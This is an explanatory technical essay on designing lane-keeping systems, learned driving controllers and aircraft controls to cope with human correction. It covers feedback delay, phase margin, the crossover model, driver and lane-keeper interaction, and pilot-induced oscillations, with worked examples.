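# Designing Learned Controllers and Automated Driving Systems to Expect Human Correction

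## Feedback, delay and the forms a human correction takes

An automated controller turns measurements, such as readings from a camera, gyroscope or speed sensor, into commands that set a steering angle, a throttle or the position of a control surface. Many controllers run with a person nearby who can intervene, such as a driver who pulls the wheel against a lane-keeping system or a pilot who overrides an autopilot. A correction is any human input meant to change what the controller is doing. Most corrections work, but some overshoot, and in others the person and the machine end up pushing against each other. The outcome depends on the controller's design as well as the person's skill, and the design is harder to get right when the controller's behaviour is learned from data rather than set by rules an engineer wrote.

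Lane-keeping assistance is a simple case. A camera finds the lane markings, and a motor turns the steering wheel when the car drifts from its position between them. In BikeRadar's *Is lane-keeping car safety tech a danger to cyclists?*, a motoring journalist describes testing a new hatchback on a rural road and moving towards the middle to leave room for a cyclist ahead. The system detected only that a white line was close and steered the car back towards the rider, so the journalist had to steer out again. This is one person's account, and the journalist thinks a considerate driver would have had the time and space to overrule the system. Some years earlier, road.cc reported a reviewer's similar warning that the wheel of a 2017 BMW "will fight you" if the driver passes a cyclist without signalling. One reader replied that the system in their own car resists only lightly.

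The turn signal conveys the driver's intention to the controller. Kia's owner's manual page *The function will be canceled when* lists a lane change with the signal on among the conditions that cancel lane keeping, and warns that the car may steer the wheel if the signal is off. But a former police driving instructor told BikeRadar that he rarely signals to pass a cyclist, since often nobody is there to benefit. Without the signal, the system must infer whether the driver means to cross the line. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), which sets the rules for emergency lane-keeping systems in new cars, states that current technology can hardly distinguish an intended crossing of a dashed line from an unintended one. It therefore requires only a warning at dashed lines and mandates steering correction only at solid ones, partly because needless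 interventions may lead drivers to switch the system off.

### The loop, and what delay does to it

The lane keeper works by feedback. Many times a second, it measures the difference between where the car is and where it should be, called the error, and turns the wheel to reduce it. Engineers call this a loop because each turn of the wheel changes the car's position, which the system then measures again. The driver forms a second loop through the same wheel, using eyes instead of a camera and arms instead of a motor.

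Gain is the strength of the response to an error of a given size. A lane keeper that turns the wheel two degrees for half a metre of drift has twice the gain of one that turns it one degree. High gain removes errors quickly, but it is not always the best choice because there are delays throughout the loop. Software takes time to find the line, the motor takes time to build up force, and a person takes time to see, decide and move. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II*, a set of lecture notes on human factors engineering, gives 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as the typical human delay in this kind of task.

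A delay does more harm when the error changes quickly. Suppose the car is swaying from side to side and the driver responds a quarter of a second late. If one full sway takes four seconds, the response trails by a sixteenth of a cycle, which hardly matters. If a sway takes one second, the same delay is a quarter of a cycle. This trailing, measured as a fraction of a cycle, is called phase lag. The car adds its own lag because turning the wheel sets how fast the car's direction changes, so the heading trails the wheel by another quarter of a cycle. At one sway per second, the two lags add up to half a cycle, and the correction arrives after the error has changed sign. The driver steers left to counter a swing to the right, but the car is already swinging left and the steering pushes it further that way.

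Whether the swaying then dies out depends on the gain around the loop. The motion fades if each trip around the loop returns a smaller sway than went in, and grows if it returns a larger one. A system is stable if a limited disturbance produces only a limited response, which requires the gain around the loop to drop below one before the lag reaches half a cycle.

Drivers manage this partly by anticipation. The car's position in the lane lags its heading by another quarter of a cycle, so a driver who steered only by distance from the line would be half a cycle behind even without any human delay. Drivers make up for this lag by looking down the road and watching the heading. Control engineers call this anticipation "lead", and according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, pilots give poor ratings to vehicles that require a lot of it.

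The same trade-off applies to the lane keeper. An automotive software engineer who spoke to BikeRadar anonymously defended the abruptness of these systems, saying that they must sometimes be heavy-handed to act soon enough to prevent a real accident, and that their makers calibrate them to startle the driver but give way easily. This is an argument for high gain with a low limit on force, which is reasonable when the driver is dozing. With the cyclist ahead, however, the driver and the lane keeper have different targets, perhaps a metre apart. The controller treats the driver's deliberate steering as a growing error, and its attempt to correct that error disturbs the driver's steering. Each increases the other's error by reducing its own, and tuning either loop alone cannot make the targets agree.

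### Controllers that learn

An engineer can write a lane keeper's rule by hand, specifying how many degrees to turn the wheel per metre of drift, up to some limit. A learned controller instead gets its rule from training, which sets a large number of adjustable values, usually in a neural network. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation is called the controller's policy.

Training from examples uses recordings that pair what the cameras and other sensors registered with what a human driver did. The training procedure adjusts the policy until its output is close to the driver's. In training by reward, the designers instead write a formula that scores what happens. This score, called the reward, might include a point for each second near the lane centre and a large penalty for a collision. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the procedure shifts the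 policy towards actions that led to higher total rewards.

The two methods fail in different ways when a person pulls on the wheel. A policy trained from examples has good guidance only in situations like the recorded ones, and in ordinary recordings of a person driving, nobody else is pulling the wheel against them, so the policy's response to a pull is an unintended by-product of training. A policy trained by reward learns whatever behaviour raised its score. If the score penalises distance from the lane centre and the simulator contains no driver, the policy responds to a pull on the wheel as it would to a gust of wind, by steering to cancel it.

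When the car drifts, a learned policy changes its steering output by some amount after some time, so it still has a gain and a delay. But no engineer chose the gain, which can differ from one stretch of road to the next and has to be measured. This already applies to production cars. S&P Global notes in a 2026 analysis of the car market that Tesla moved early to end-to-end driving, in which one trained system turns camera images into steering commands.

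### Six forms of correction

People correct machines in ways that differ mainly in who holds control, both while the correction lasts and once it is over.

| Form | What the person does | Control during it | Control after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | Adds a small push while the machine keeps steering | Both | Machine |
| Override | Gives a command that replaces the machine's for as long as it lasts | Human | Machine, at once or when the person re-engages it |
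| Takeover | Assumes the whole control task | Human | Human, until they hand it back |
| Emergency stop | Triggers a halt | A fixed stopping routine | Nobody, until a person restarts the machine |
| Remote instruction | Sends advice or a permission from elsewhere | Machine | Machine |
| Judgement given afterwards | Rates a finished action or marks a better one | Machine (the action is over) | Machine, perhaps with a changed policy |

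The research literature distinguishes shared control from traded control. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) traces the first term to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 described shared control as human and machine working on the same task at the same time. In traded control, they work on the same task at different times. A nudge is a form of shared control, and overrides and takeovers are forms of traded control, although on an ordinary steering column the difference depends on how hard the driver pushes.

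Actual regulations do not follow these distinctions neatly. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver supervises. It defines driver override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes through the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering, which is broad enough to include nudges. A system may let the driver make minor sideways corrections, for instance to avoid a pothole. A firmer steering input must override the lane assistance, and the force required may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

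The system's response to an override depends on which control the driver used. The system resumes speed control after the driver presses the accelerator harder than it would, but if the driver brakes harder than it would, speed assistance stays off until the driver separately reactivates it. A brief press of the brake is therefore much more like taking over speed control than temporarily overriding it, and a driver who has not learned the difference can be wrong a few seconds later about whether the system is controlling the car's speed.

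An emergency stop is useful only if it leaves the machine in a safe state. Cutting the power to a robot arm may leave it safely still, but a car at motorway speed needs brakes and steering to stop, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. How the machine restarts also matters. Under UNECE's rules, once an emergency system has braked a car to a standstill, the assistance may not move the car again without input from the driver.

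Assembly's *SAE revises levels of vehicle automation* reports that the engineering body SAE has distinguished remote driving from remote assistance in its levels standard since the 2021 revision. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance, which is a form of takeover. A remote assistant only informs or advises, for example by confirming that the car may pass a stalled lorry, and the car does the driving. People at the roadside also give instructions. A draft regulation of April 2026, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, would require automated driving systems to have some way of detecting and responding to road safety agents. The permitted means include handing control to a person in the car, remote intervention, and letting the agent drive.

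Unlike the other forms of correction, a judgement given afterwards does not change the action it concerns. It affects later behaviour only if somebody uses it in further training, so it has no effect on a controller with a fixed policy.

### Who has to be ready

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who must be ready to correct the system. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to intervene at every moment. UNECE's Regulation 171 classes the systems it covers as Level 2 and states that responsibility stays with the driver. At Level 3 the system drives by itself under set conditions, and the person in the seat may look away but must take over when the system issues a request. For Level 3 lane keeping,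 UNECE's Regulation 157 puts the activated system in primary control and requires any on-board display the driver was using for other things to shut off when the system issues that request. At Level 4 the system must reach a safe state without help, so nobody in the car needs to be ready. A Level 4 system may still alert the people inside, and some Level 3 systems can bring themselves to safety, but safety depends on the person's response at Level 3 and not at Level 4.

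For now, most automated driving requires a person who is ready to intervene at every moment, and this arrangement is becoming more common. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, and expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own, because of high cost, weak demand and the manufacturer's liability whenever Level 3 is active. It forecasts much faster growth for hands-free Level 2 systems. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), from a European road safety group, reports that UNECE delegates endorsed a wider range of assisted driving features that January, and calls the technology risky. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the first global regulation for fully automated driving, adopted in June, along with amendments that cover vehicles without traditional driver controls.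 A passenger in such a vehicle cannot nudge the wheel and can only request a stop or rely on help from someone outside.

### What a controller has to be designed for

A controller can pass every test on its own and still behave badly in use. The European Commission's two lane-keeping tests described here are sensible, but neither measures the car's path while the driver and the lane keeper are correcting each other. In the first, a test driver takes the car along a gentle curve at 72 kilometres per hour so that it drifts towards a solid line at 0.2 or 0.5 metres per second, then applies no force to the steering wheel. The car passes if it goes no more than 0.3 metres over the line. In the second, the driver overrides the system, and the car passes if this takes no more than 50 newtons of force and the steering support does not vanish suddenly.

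The controller, the vehicle and the human work as one system, and the human adapts to the rest of it. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes summarise experiments by the control engineer Duane McRuer and colleagues in which operators changed their behaviour to suit the machine. When a movement of the control set the machine's speed, operators responded roughly in proportion to the error. When it set the acceleration, they added lead. The combined behaviour of human and machine was much the same each time. A designer who changes the controller therefore also changes how the driver behaves. If the steering wheel becomes stiffer, the driver pushes harder, and is still pushing harder at the moment the wheel gives way.

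The design problem is then to choose a controller that works well in combination with the human, across the range of people who will use it and the ways they will respond. One objection is that nobody can model the human. The same lecture notes call human modelling "notoriously problematic" but make an exception for manual control and tracking tasks. That exception covers how a driver steers along a path, but not whether the driver notices a cyclist or decides to trust the car.

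A lane keeper can "expect correction" in more than one sense. It can remain stable, so that after the driver pulls out around a cyclist and the lane keeper responds, the car settles instead of weaving. It can also yield, so that the car takes the wider line the driver asked for. A very stiff lane keeper can be stable under correction and never yield. One that disengages at the first touch yields completely, but may leave the driver's full force suddenly unopposed, so that the car lurches towards the oncoming lane.

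The third meaning is learning properly from the correction, which takes days or months, while the other two take seconds. A car that yields to its driver a hundred times but keeps no record will still drive too close to the next cyclist. A car that does keep a record can still learn the wrong lesson from a single pull on the wheel. The driver meant that the car should give cyclists more room, but the same pull is also consistent with driving nearer the middle of every road or avoiding a pothole that happened to be there.

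## How corrections grow into oscillation

Pilots change their control rule from one aircraft to the next, but they do it so regularly that pilot and aircraft together are easier to describe than the pilot alone. In 1930, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan wrote that a mathematical treatment of piloted flight was almost impossible because pilots change their rule in this way, perhaps without noticing. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes them and reviews three decades of measurements that overturned much of their conclusion. Engineers can use the combined description of pilot and aircraft to calculate how strong and how late a correction can be before it adds to the error it should remove.

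### How people adapt to the machine

The measurements come from tracking tasks. An operator holds a small, stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and tries to keep a moving mark on a fixed line while a random-looking signal keeps pushing the mark away. The screen shows only the error. Between runs, the experimenters change whether the stick sets the controlled object's position, speed, or acceleration.

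McRuer and Krendel compared recordings of the error with recordings of the stick. When the stick set speed, its trace was almost a scaled copy of the error trace, shifted by 0.14 seconds. With the other two kinds of machine, the traces looked nothing alike until the researchers integrated one of them over time, which let them see what the operator was responding to.

| What the stick sets | What the operator's movements followed | Delay |
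|---|---|---|
| Position | The accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| Speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration | How fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

These delays are rough because the researchers estimated them by sliding one trace over the other by eye. The position run also used a relatively untrained non-pilot, while the other two used a professional instructor pilot, so the difference between 0.14 and 0.18 seconds means little. The 0.14 and 0.43 second delays both come from the instructor pilot, and McRuer and Krendel attribute the difference to anticipation, since an operator who has to work out where the error is heading responds later. The acceleration run also contained a nearly regular sway that was absent from the disturbance, so the loop itself was producing it. When the same pilot controlled a machine that ran away unless constantly corrected, the delay fell to 0.07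 seconds.

Keeping a car's heading at low or moderate speed resembles the speed-controlled task. Keeping its position in the lane by watching only the lane markers, with little view of the road ahead, resembles the acceleration-controlled task.

In each case the operator supplied what the machine lacked. A position-controlled machine does nothing over time, so the operator did the accumulating. An acceleration-controlled machine accumulates twice, and the operator cancelled one of the two by responding to the rate of change. McRuer and Krendel can therefore describe all three combinations with one equation, the crossover model:

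$$Y(s) = \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-\tau s}}{s}$$

Here $Y(s)$ describes how the human and machine together respond to an error. The factor $1/s$ represents accumulation over time, and $e^{-\tau s}$ represents a delay of $\tau$ seconds. The human and machine bring the output back at a speed equal to $\omega_c$ times the error $\tau$ seconds ago. With $\omega_c = 3$, a heading error of two degrees makes the car turn back at six degrees per second after the delay.

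The constant $\omega_c$ is also the crossover frequency, at which the gain around the loop equals one. It is measured in radians per second, and a cycle is $2\pi$ radians, so 3 radians per second is a little under half a cycle per second. Operators have good reason to want a high crossover frequency because it reduces their error. When the disturbance contains only frequencies up to some limit $\omega_i$, well below $\omega_c$, the average squared error is about $\frac{1}{3}(\omega_i/\omega_c)^2$ of the average squared disturbance, so doubling $\omega_c$ halves the typical error.

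The model omits the small random movements that every operator adds, which no function of the error explains, and it fits poorly at frequencies far from crossover. The volunteers were practised, motivated and giving the task their full attention, so McRuer and Krendel consider the measured crossover frequencies higher, and the delays lower, than in ordinary flying. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes add that the model treats the human as a black box and cannot account for an operator who changes strategy partway through. It describes a skilled person who is already correcting steadily, so it does not cover a driver who has just looked up from a phone.

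### How much delay a loop can stand

Suppose the error oscillates at frequency $\omega$. In the crossover model, the response is $\omega_c/\omega$ times as large as the error and lags it by $\pi/2 + \omega\tau$ radians. The accumulation causes the lag of $\pi/2$, a quarter of a cycle, and the delay adds $\omega\tau$.

For the loop to be stable, the lag at the crossover frequency must be less than half a cycle, or $\pi$ radians. The amount left over is the phase margin:

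$$\varphi_m = \pi - \left(\frac{\pi}{2} + \omega_c\tau\right) = \frac{\pi}{2} - \omega_c\tau$$

The margin reaches zero when $\omega_c\tau = \pi/2$, or about 1.57. Any sway then continues at a constant size, and beyond that limit it grows. A person can reach the limit by responding too strongly or too late, since it depends only on the product of response strength and delay.

For a crossover frequency $\omega_c$ of 3 radians per second and a delay $\tau$, closing the loop gives the equation $s + \omega_c e^{-\tau s} = 0$. Its solutions give the frequency of the sway and how quickly it grows or fades.

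| Delay | Phase margin | What follows a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 38 degrees | A sway every 1.5 s, each about a seventh the size of the last |
| 0.5 s | 4 degrees | A sway every 2.0 s, each about 12% smaller than the last |
| 0.55 s | −5 degrees | A sway every 2.2 s, each about 15% larger than the last |

Raising the delay from 0.5 to 0.55 seconds, as in the last two rows, makes the swaying grow instead of die out. Both changes are slow, so the driver would notice little difference during the first few swings. With a delay of 0.5 seconds the swaying takes more than ten seconds to halve, and with 0.55 seconds it takes about eleven seconds to double.

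Some overshoot is normal even in a stable loop. McRuer and Krendel show that the crossover model returns to its target without overshooting only while $\omega_c\tau$ stays below $1/e$, about 0.37. At 3 radians per second, that requires a delay of 0.12 seconds or less, which is near the shortest people can manage. Somebody who corrects this firmly will usually go slightly past the target and come back. The overshoot becomes a problem when it is comparable in size to the original error.

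McRuer and Krendel fit the model to averaged data from trained operators. They found a crossover frequency of about 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds when the operators controlled speed, and 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds when they controlled acceleration. By the formula above, the operators' margins were roughly 41 and 29 degrees. The operators corrected more slowly when the delay was longer, but they still ended up closer to the limit.

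The margin also shrinks as the disturbance slows down. The operator's muscles relax and the effective delay lengthens, by about 0.08 seconds for each radian per second that the disturbance's bandwidth falls, while the crossover frequency hardly changes. Extrapolating this trend gives a margin of zero when there is no disturbance. McRuer and Krendel support this with the common observation that small signals keep circulating around the loop while an operator is actively in control, even when nothing is disturbing it. In practice, people tend to ignore errors below a certain size, which lowers their effective gain and keeps the residual motion small. But a person steering attentively in calm conditions may have less margin than one who is working hard.

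### What drivers do about it

Drivers anticipate by watching the car's heading as well as its position in the lane. Carson (1975), in *Development of a Strategy Model of the Driver*, builds a driver model on these two quantities. Leaving out delays for the moment, the steering angle is

$$\delta = -k_y\, y - k_\psi\, \psi$$

where $y$ is the car's distance from where the driver wants it, $\psi$ is its heading relative to the road, and $k_y$ and $k_\psi$ are the driver's gains for each. With a simplified car, the damping of the resulting motion is proportional to $k_\psi/\sqrt{k_y}$. If a driver responds more sharply to position and no more sharply to heading, the car sways more. If $k_\psi$ is zero there is no damping at all, and the car weaves for ever even though the driver responds instantly.

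Carson's full model restores the response time and adds a threshold for each quantity, so the driver leaves the wheel alone until the car is far enough out of position or pointing far enough off the road. Carson suggests that drivers may wait because they don't perceive small errors, or because they see them and don't care. He set the gains and thresholds separately for each driver, using recordings from a moving-base simulator.

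Later models keep this structure but replace position and heading with what the driver sees. *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020) models the driver's force on the wheel as a weighted sum of two visual angles, one to a near point on the road and one to a far point. The near angle combines the car's sideways offset with its heading, and the far angle indicates the bend ahead. The weights come from driving data and represent the driver's style. Including this driver model in the design of a steering assistant is meant to reduce conflict between the driver and the assistant.

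Delay is harder to determine for drivers than for laboratory operators. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) simulates three drivers with processing delays of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, who rely to varying degrees on forces from an assisted steering wheel. If all three corrected with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, their phase margins would be about 73, 38 and 4 degrees. These delays are simulation settings and do not establish how delays are distributed among real drivers. They still illustrate the designer's difficulty, since a gain that suits the quickest of these drivers would leave the slowest with almost no phase margin.

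Seeing ahead makes up for some of the delay. *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior* (Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 44 people used a steering wheel to make an object on a screen follow an unpredictable moving line. Each person did 40 one-minute trials over a week. One group saw only the line's current position, and the others also saw its path over the next 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

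The group without preview lost the object off the display in 68 of 440 trials, and the group with one second of preview lost it in 18. Practice also helped. The no-preview group lost the object 18 times in their first five trials each and 3 times in their last five. Yet by the last trial, that group's average error was only 6% smaller than if nobody had touched the wheel, compared with 57% smaller for the group with one second of preview. The results with 1.5 seconds of preview were slightly worse than with one second, but the difference was well within chance. A single large mistake could also send the object off the display, so these counts measure loss of control in general, not just oscillation. They suggest that much of drivers' stability comes from looking down the road, and a driver making an urgent correction may be looking at something closer.

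Crash statistics are a poor guide to how often drivers over-correct in traffic. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, counts 37,654 fatal crashes, but what is known about the drivers comes largely from police reports. In the National Safety Council's analysis of such reports, *Improper Driving and Road Rage*, 63.7% of vehicles in fatal crashes had no driver-related factor. The categories are also broad. *People Table 34. Drivers of Passenger Vehicles in Fatal Crashes*, from FMCSA, the federal regulator of trucks and buses, lists careless driving for 9.0% of drivers in single-vehicle fatal crashes in 2019 and improper lane use for 3.8%. A driver who drifted onto the verge and steered back too hard could fall under either. A separate count of over-corrections would still combine a single oversized pull with a series of growing swings. The distinction matters because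 the growing swings are a stability problem and the single pull may not be, but telling them apart would take a recording of the steering wheel's movement.

### Two correctors on the same error

Suppose a driver and a lane keeper both notice that the car is pointing slightly towards the verge. Each corrects the heading with a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds. Either one alone has a phase margin of 38 degrees and would bring the car straight within a few seconds. But both act on the same car, so their corrections add:

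$$\frac{3e^{-0.3s}}{s} + \frac{3e^{-0.3s}}{s} = \frac{6e^{-0.3s}}{s}$$

Together, the driver and the lane keeper are equivalent to a single corrector with a crossover frequency of 6. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the stability limit is $\pi/(2 \times 0.3)$, or 5.24, so the loop is unstable. The car swings once every 1.2 seconds, and each swing is about 45% larger than the one before. A one-degree swing grows to two degrees in a little over two seconds, and the swings keep growing until the driver lets go or the lane keeper reaches the limit of its force. Testing the driver and the lane keeper separately would not reveal a fault in either.

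The result depends on the lane keeper being as slow as the driver. If its delay is 0.1 seconds and nothing else changes, the combined crossover frequency is about 5.2 and the effective delay is the average of the two, 0.2 seconds. The phase margin is then about 30 degrees, only a little less than the driver had alone. A fast lane keeper can therefore add its corrections to the driver's fairly safely, and designers should worry about slow image processing or a sluggish steering motor as much as about gain. A learned lane keeper's gain may vary from one stretch of road to the next, so the sum of the two gains has to stay under the limit even on the stretch where the lane keeper's gain is highest.

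One objection is that people steer less strongly when something else is helping, and there is good evidence for this. McRuer and Krendel report that when experimenters made a machine more sensitive, operators lowered their own gain to match, and the crossover frequency of the whole loop stayed the same. Operators also lowered their gain when a disturbance became so rapid that trying to correct for it would have increased the error. If drivers treat a lane keeper as extra sensitivity in the car, they will keep the total near 3 and the oscillation will never start.

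The lane keeper already supplies a gain of 3, so to keep the total at 3 the driver has to supply nothing, resting a hand on the wheel and letting the system steer. That is roughly what happens on a quiet motorway. A driver who wants to keep contributing must cut their gain by more than a quarter just to bring the total down to the limit of 5.24. Cutting it by two thirds, to 1, leaves a phase margin of 21 degrees, well short of the 38 the driver had without help.

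The adjustment also takes time. McRuer and Krendel state the rule for operators who have already adjusted, and their experiments changed the machine's sensitivity without adding a second corrector that switches on and off. A lane keeper that activates only when the car nears the line adds its whole gain at once to that of a driver who has been steering without it. Carson's thresholds suggest that drivers may also leave small errors to the lane keeper, then join in at full strength when an error becomes large enough to notice. If so, the two gains add up only in larger disturbances, and a test with gentle ones would miss the effect.

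Urgency can prevent the reduction altogether. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes an F-14 fighter refueling in flight. In the last seconds before contact, the pilot switched from holding formation with the tanker to aiming the fuel probe at the basket trailing behind it. This required precision of inches rather than feet, and the pilot's stick movements tripled in size. The aircraft then went violently out of control, although restricted actuators on that test aircraft also played a large part. Similarly, a driver who sees a cyclist at the last moment has no reason to steer more gently merely because the lane keeper has just switched on.

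So the objection holds for steady driving with a system the driver knows. It is weakest for sudden, large corrections, which a lane keeper's designer most needs to get right.

### Harmless oscillations and dangerous ones

Aviation has the longest record of people oscillating with the machines they control. The National Research Council divides pilot-induced oscillations into three categories. The calculations above belong to Category I, in which the aircraft responds in proportion to the pilot's commands and neither pilot nor aircraft changes its behaviour during the oscillation. The other two categories involve actuators reaching their limits or more complicated changes in the aircraft or the pilot.

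When the pilot is correcting a visible error, oscillations typically fall between 2 and 5 radians per second, or roughly one cycle every one to three seconds. These frequencies are consistent with the crossover model, which oscillates at $\pi/(2\tau)$ at the edge of stability, where $\tau$ is the total delay. An oscillation at 5 radians per second corresponds to a delay of about 0.3 seconds, which is plausible for a person alone. One at 2 radians per second corresponds to about 0.8 seconds, which requires a good deal of lag from the aircraft. This is only a rough check, because a wide range of delays would pass it.

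Faster oscillations need other explanations. Pilots sometimes stop reacting to each error and move the stick in time with the aircraft's motion, which the National Research Council places at 4 to 10 radians per second. The Council treats such a pilot as a pure gain with no delay, which makes sense because a regular swing is easy to predict. A pilot may start by correcting errors and slip into this pattern as the oscillation develops. A rapid shaking known as "ratchet" occurs at 10 to 20 radians per second and involves the fast dynamics of the pilot's nerves and muscles.

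Most oscillations do no harm. Testing of the Saab J-35, a Swedish fighter, produced 15 oscillation incidents in 1960, and 7 of them happened on a pilot's first flight in the type. We can't calculate a rate without the number of flights in each group, but a pilot has only one first flight in a type, so 7 out of 15 is a large share. It fits the idea that these pilots had not yet adjusted their gain to the aircraft. The National Research Council treats such incidents as a normal part of learning. The pilot's gain is briefly too high and the aircraft begins to swing. The immediate remedy is to let go of the stick and let the aircraft's own stability settle it, and practice corrects the gain. Experienced pilots also produce short, small oscillations called "bobbles" during precise work, but these die out without affecting control.

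Even the best pilots can get into dangerous oscillations. These tend to begin when a task suddenly becomes much more demanding, for instance after a large upset or close to another aircraft, where the pilot cannot let go of the controls. The pilot's gain is too high, and the pilot cannot lower it in that situation. Practice does not solve the problem if the cause is in the aircraft. The National Research Council names excessive lag and unsuitable sensitivity as the main design faults behind severe Category I events, and considers an aircraft that responds too strongly a bigger problem than one that responds too weakly. In the model, lag in the aircraft adds to $\tau$, and excess sensitivity raises $\omega_c$ until the pilot adapts.

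A pilot can provoke a Category I oscillation by raising their gain and stop it by relaxing, so test crews can look for one deliberately. A lane keeper could be tested the same way, with a test driver steering more and more tightly against a disturbance and recording when the car begins to weave. In the two-corrector example, letting go stops the weaving because the lane keeper is stable by itself. But the car then follows the lane keeper's path, and if the driver was pulling out to pass a cyclist, that path leads back towards the cyclist.

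## Actuator limits and sudden changes in what the human is controlling

Gradually raising a pilot's gain is a safe way to test for oscillations only if the aircraft responds to large commands as it does to small ones. Many of the worst oscillations happened in aircraft that responded differently to large commands. Test pilots describe aircraft that were docile until moments before they went out of control, and they call the boundary a cliff. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) reports cliffs mainly in Category II oscillations, where an actuator reaches the limit of its speed or travel, and in Category III, where the aircraft or the pilot switches to different behavior partway through.

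### A control surface that cannot keep up

Suppose a pilot moves the stick smoothly back and forth at frequency $\omega$, commanding a control surface to swing $A$ degrees each way. To follow exactly, the surface must move at up to $A\omega$ degrees per second. With $A = 20$ degrees and $\omega = 6$ radians per second, or about one cycle per second, that is 120 degrees per second. An actuator with a rate limit $R$ of 40 degrees per second moves at its maximum rate the whole time, first one way and then the other, so the surface's position over time traces a triangle wave instead of a smooth curve.

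The surface travels in one direction for half a cycle, or $\pi/\omega$ seconds, so it gets only $\pi R/(2\omega)$ degrees to either side of centre. It turns round when the command, already on its way back, passes it. If that happens at an angle $\theta$ after the command's peak, then

$$A\cos\theta = \frac{\pi R}{2\omega}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\pi R}{2A\omega}\right)$$

In the example, the surface reaches 10.5 degrees instead of 20 and reverses 0.17 seconds late, a phase lag of 58 degrees. The formula holds when the demanded rate is more than about 1.9 times the limit. Below about 1.4 times the limit, the surface falls behind in the middle of each stroke but catches up before the command reverses, so it reverses on time.

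| Rate demanded, as a multiple of the limit | Lag at the turning points | Travel, as a share of the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 degrees | 100% |
| 1.9 | 34 degrees | 83% |
| 3 | 58 degrees | 52% |
| 4 | 67 degrees | 39% |

From the first row to the second, the pilot moves the stick less than 50% farther, but 34 degrees of lag appear.

Flight recordings can be used to check this geometry because the travel depends only on the rate limit and the frequency. In the 1992 crash of the YF-22, a prototype fighter, the tail surfaces moved at their limit of 60 degrees per second while the aircraft oscillated at 4.2 radians per second. The formula gives a travel of 22 degrees in each direction, and the National Research Council reports about 20. For the aircraft's thrust nozzles, which were limited to 40 degrees per second, the formula gives 15 degrees, and the recorded travel was 14. The formula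 fits less well for an oscillation of the C-17 transport, whose ailerons covered 65 degrees between their extremes. That travel takes nearly two seconds at 37 degrees per second, but half a cycle lasted only one second, so the two extremes cannot belong to the same swing of a steady oscillation.

A saturated surface also moves less than the pilot asked, which lowers the gain around the loop and works in the pilot's favour. The crossover model shows which effect wins. The smooth component of a triangular swing is $8/\pi^2$ of its peak, so the actuator multiplies the loop's gain by $(8/\pi^2)\cos\theta$. A sway sustains itself when the total lag is half a cycle and the total gain is one:

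$$\omega\tau + \theta = \frac{\pi}{2}, \qquad \frac{\omega_c}{\omega}\cdot\frac{8}{\pi^2}\cos\theta = 1$$

Putting the first condition into the second gives

$$\omega_c\tau = \frac{\pi^2}{8}\cdot\frac{\omega\tau}{\sin\omega\tau}$$

The last fraction is never below one, so $\omega_c\tau$ must be at least $\pi^2/8$, or 1.23, which corresponds to a phase margin (the lag the loop can still absorb) of about 19 degrees. With less margin, larger sways can grow even though small ones die out, but with more, the loss of gain always outweighs the extra lag.

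The Council's worked example gives nearly the same threshold, a margin under 20 degrees. Rate limiting alone therefore causes oscillation only when the pilot is already correcting very tightly, which helps explain why cliffs are rare and hard to reproduce. This also leaves some doubt about whether rate limiting starts severe oscillations. Most recorded cases show heavy rate limiting, but the Council acknowledges that other delays may have started many of them, with the actuators saturating only as the motion grew.

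The problem is worse in many modern aircraft than in this simple loop, because the same actuators also carry out automatic stabilisation. An actuator already moving at its maximum speed to follow the pilot's commands has no spare speed for stabilisation.

In some older aircraft, the pilot could feel when the control surface was not keeping up with the stick. When the hydraulic valve reached its stop, the stick became hard to move and could get only about two degrees of surface angle ahead of the surface. Fly-by-wire aircraft send the pilot's commands electrically, so unless the designers add an artificial cue, the stick moves just as freely when the surface lags behind.

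### A careful test that gave no warning

The F-14 that went out of control behind a tanker was testing a backup control module. The module cut the maximum speed of the stabilator, the movable tailplane, from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The test team knew this might cause oscillations, so the pilot closed on the tanker in stages and assessed the handling at each distance. The handling was excellent down to about five feet from the refuelling basket.

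The oscillation began as the probe made contact. The pilot cut the engines to idle and extended the speedbrakes, but the F-14 rose above the tanker's tail and banked to 90 degrees before the probe pulled free. A chase aircraft 500 feet to the side had to manoeuvre hard to avoid it.

On a later flight that ended the same way, instruments recorded stick movements tripling just before contact. For illustration, a stabilator swinging 1.5 degrees either way at 4 radians per second would need to move at up to 6 degrees per second, comfortably within the reduced limit. Tripling the swing at the same frequency would require 18 degrees per second, which is 1.8 times the reduced limit but only about half the normal one. The team had varied the distance to the tanker, but the danger depended on the size of the stick movements, which jumped only in the last seconds. The National Research Council concluded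 that expanding a test in small steps may fail to reveal Category II and III oscillations.

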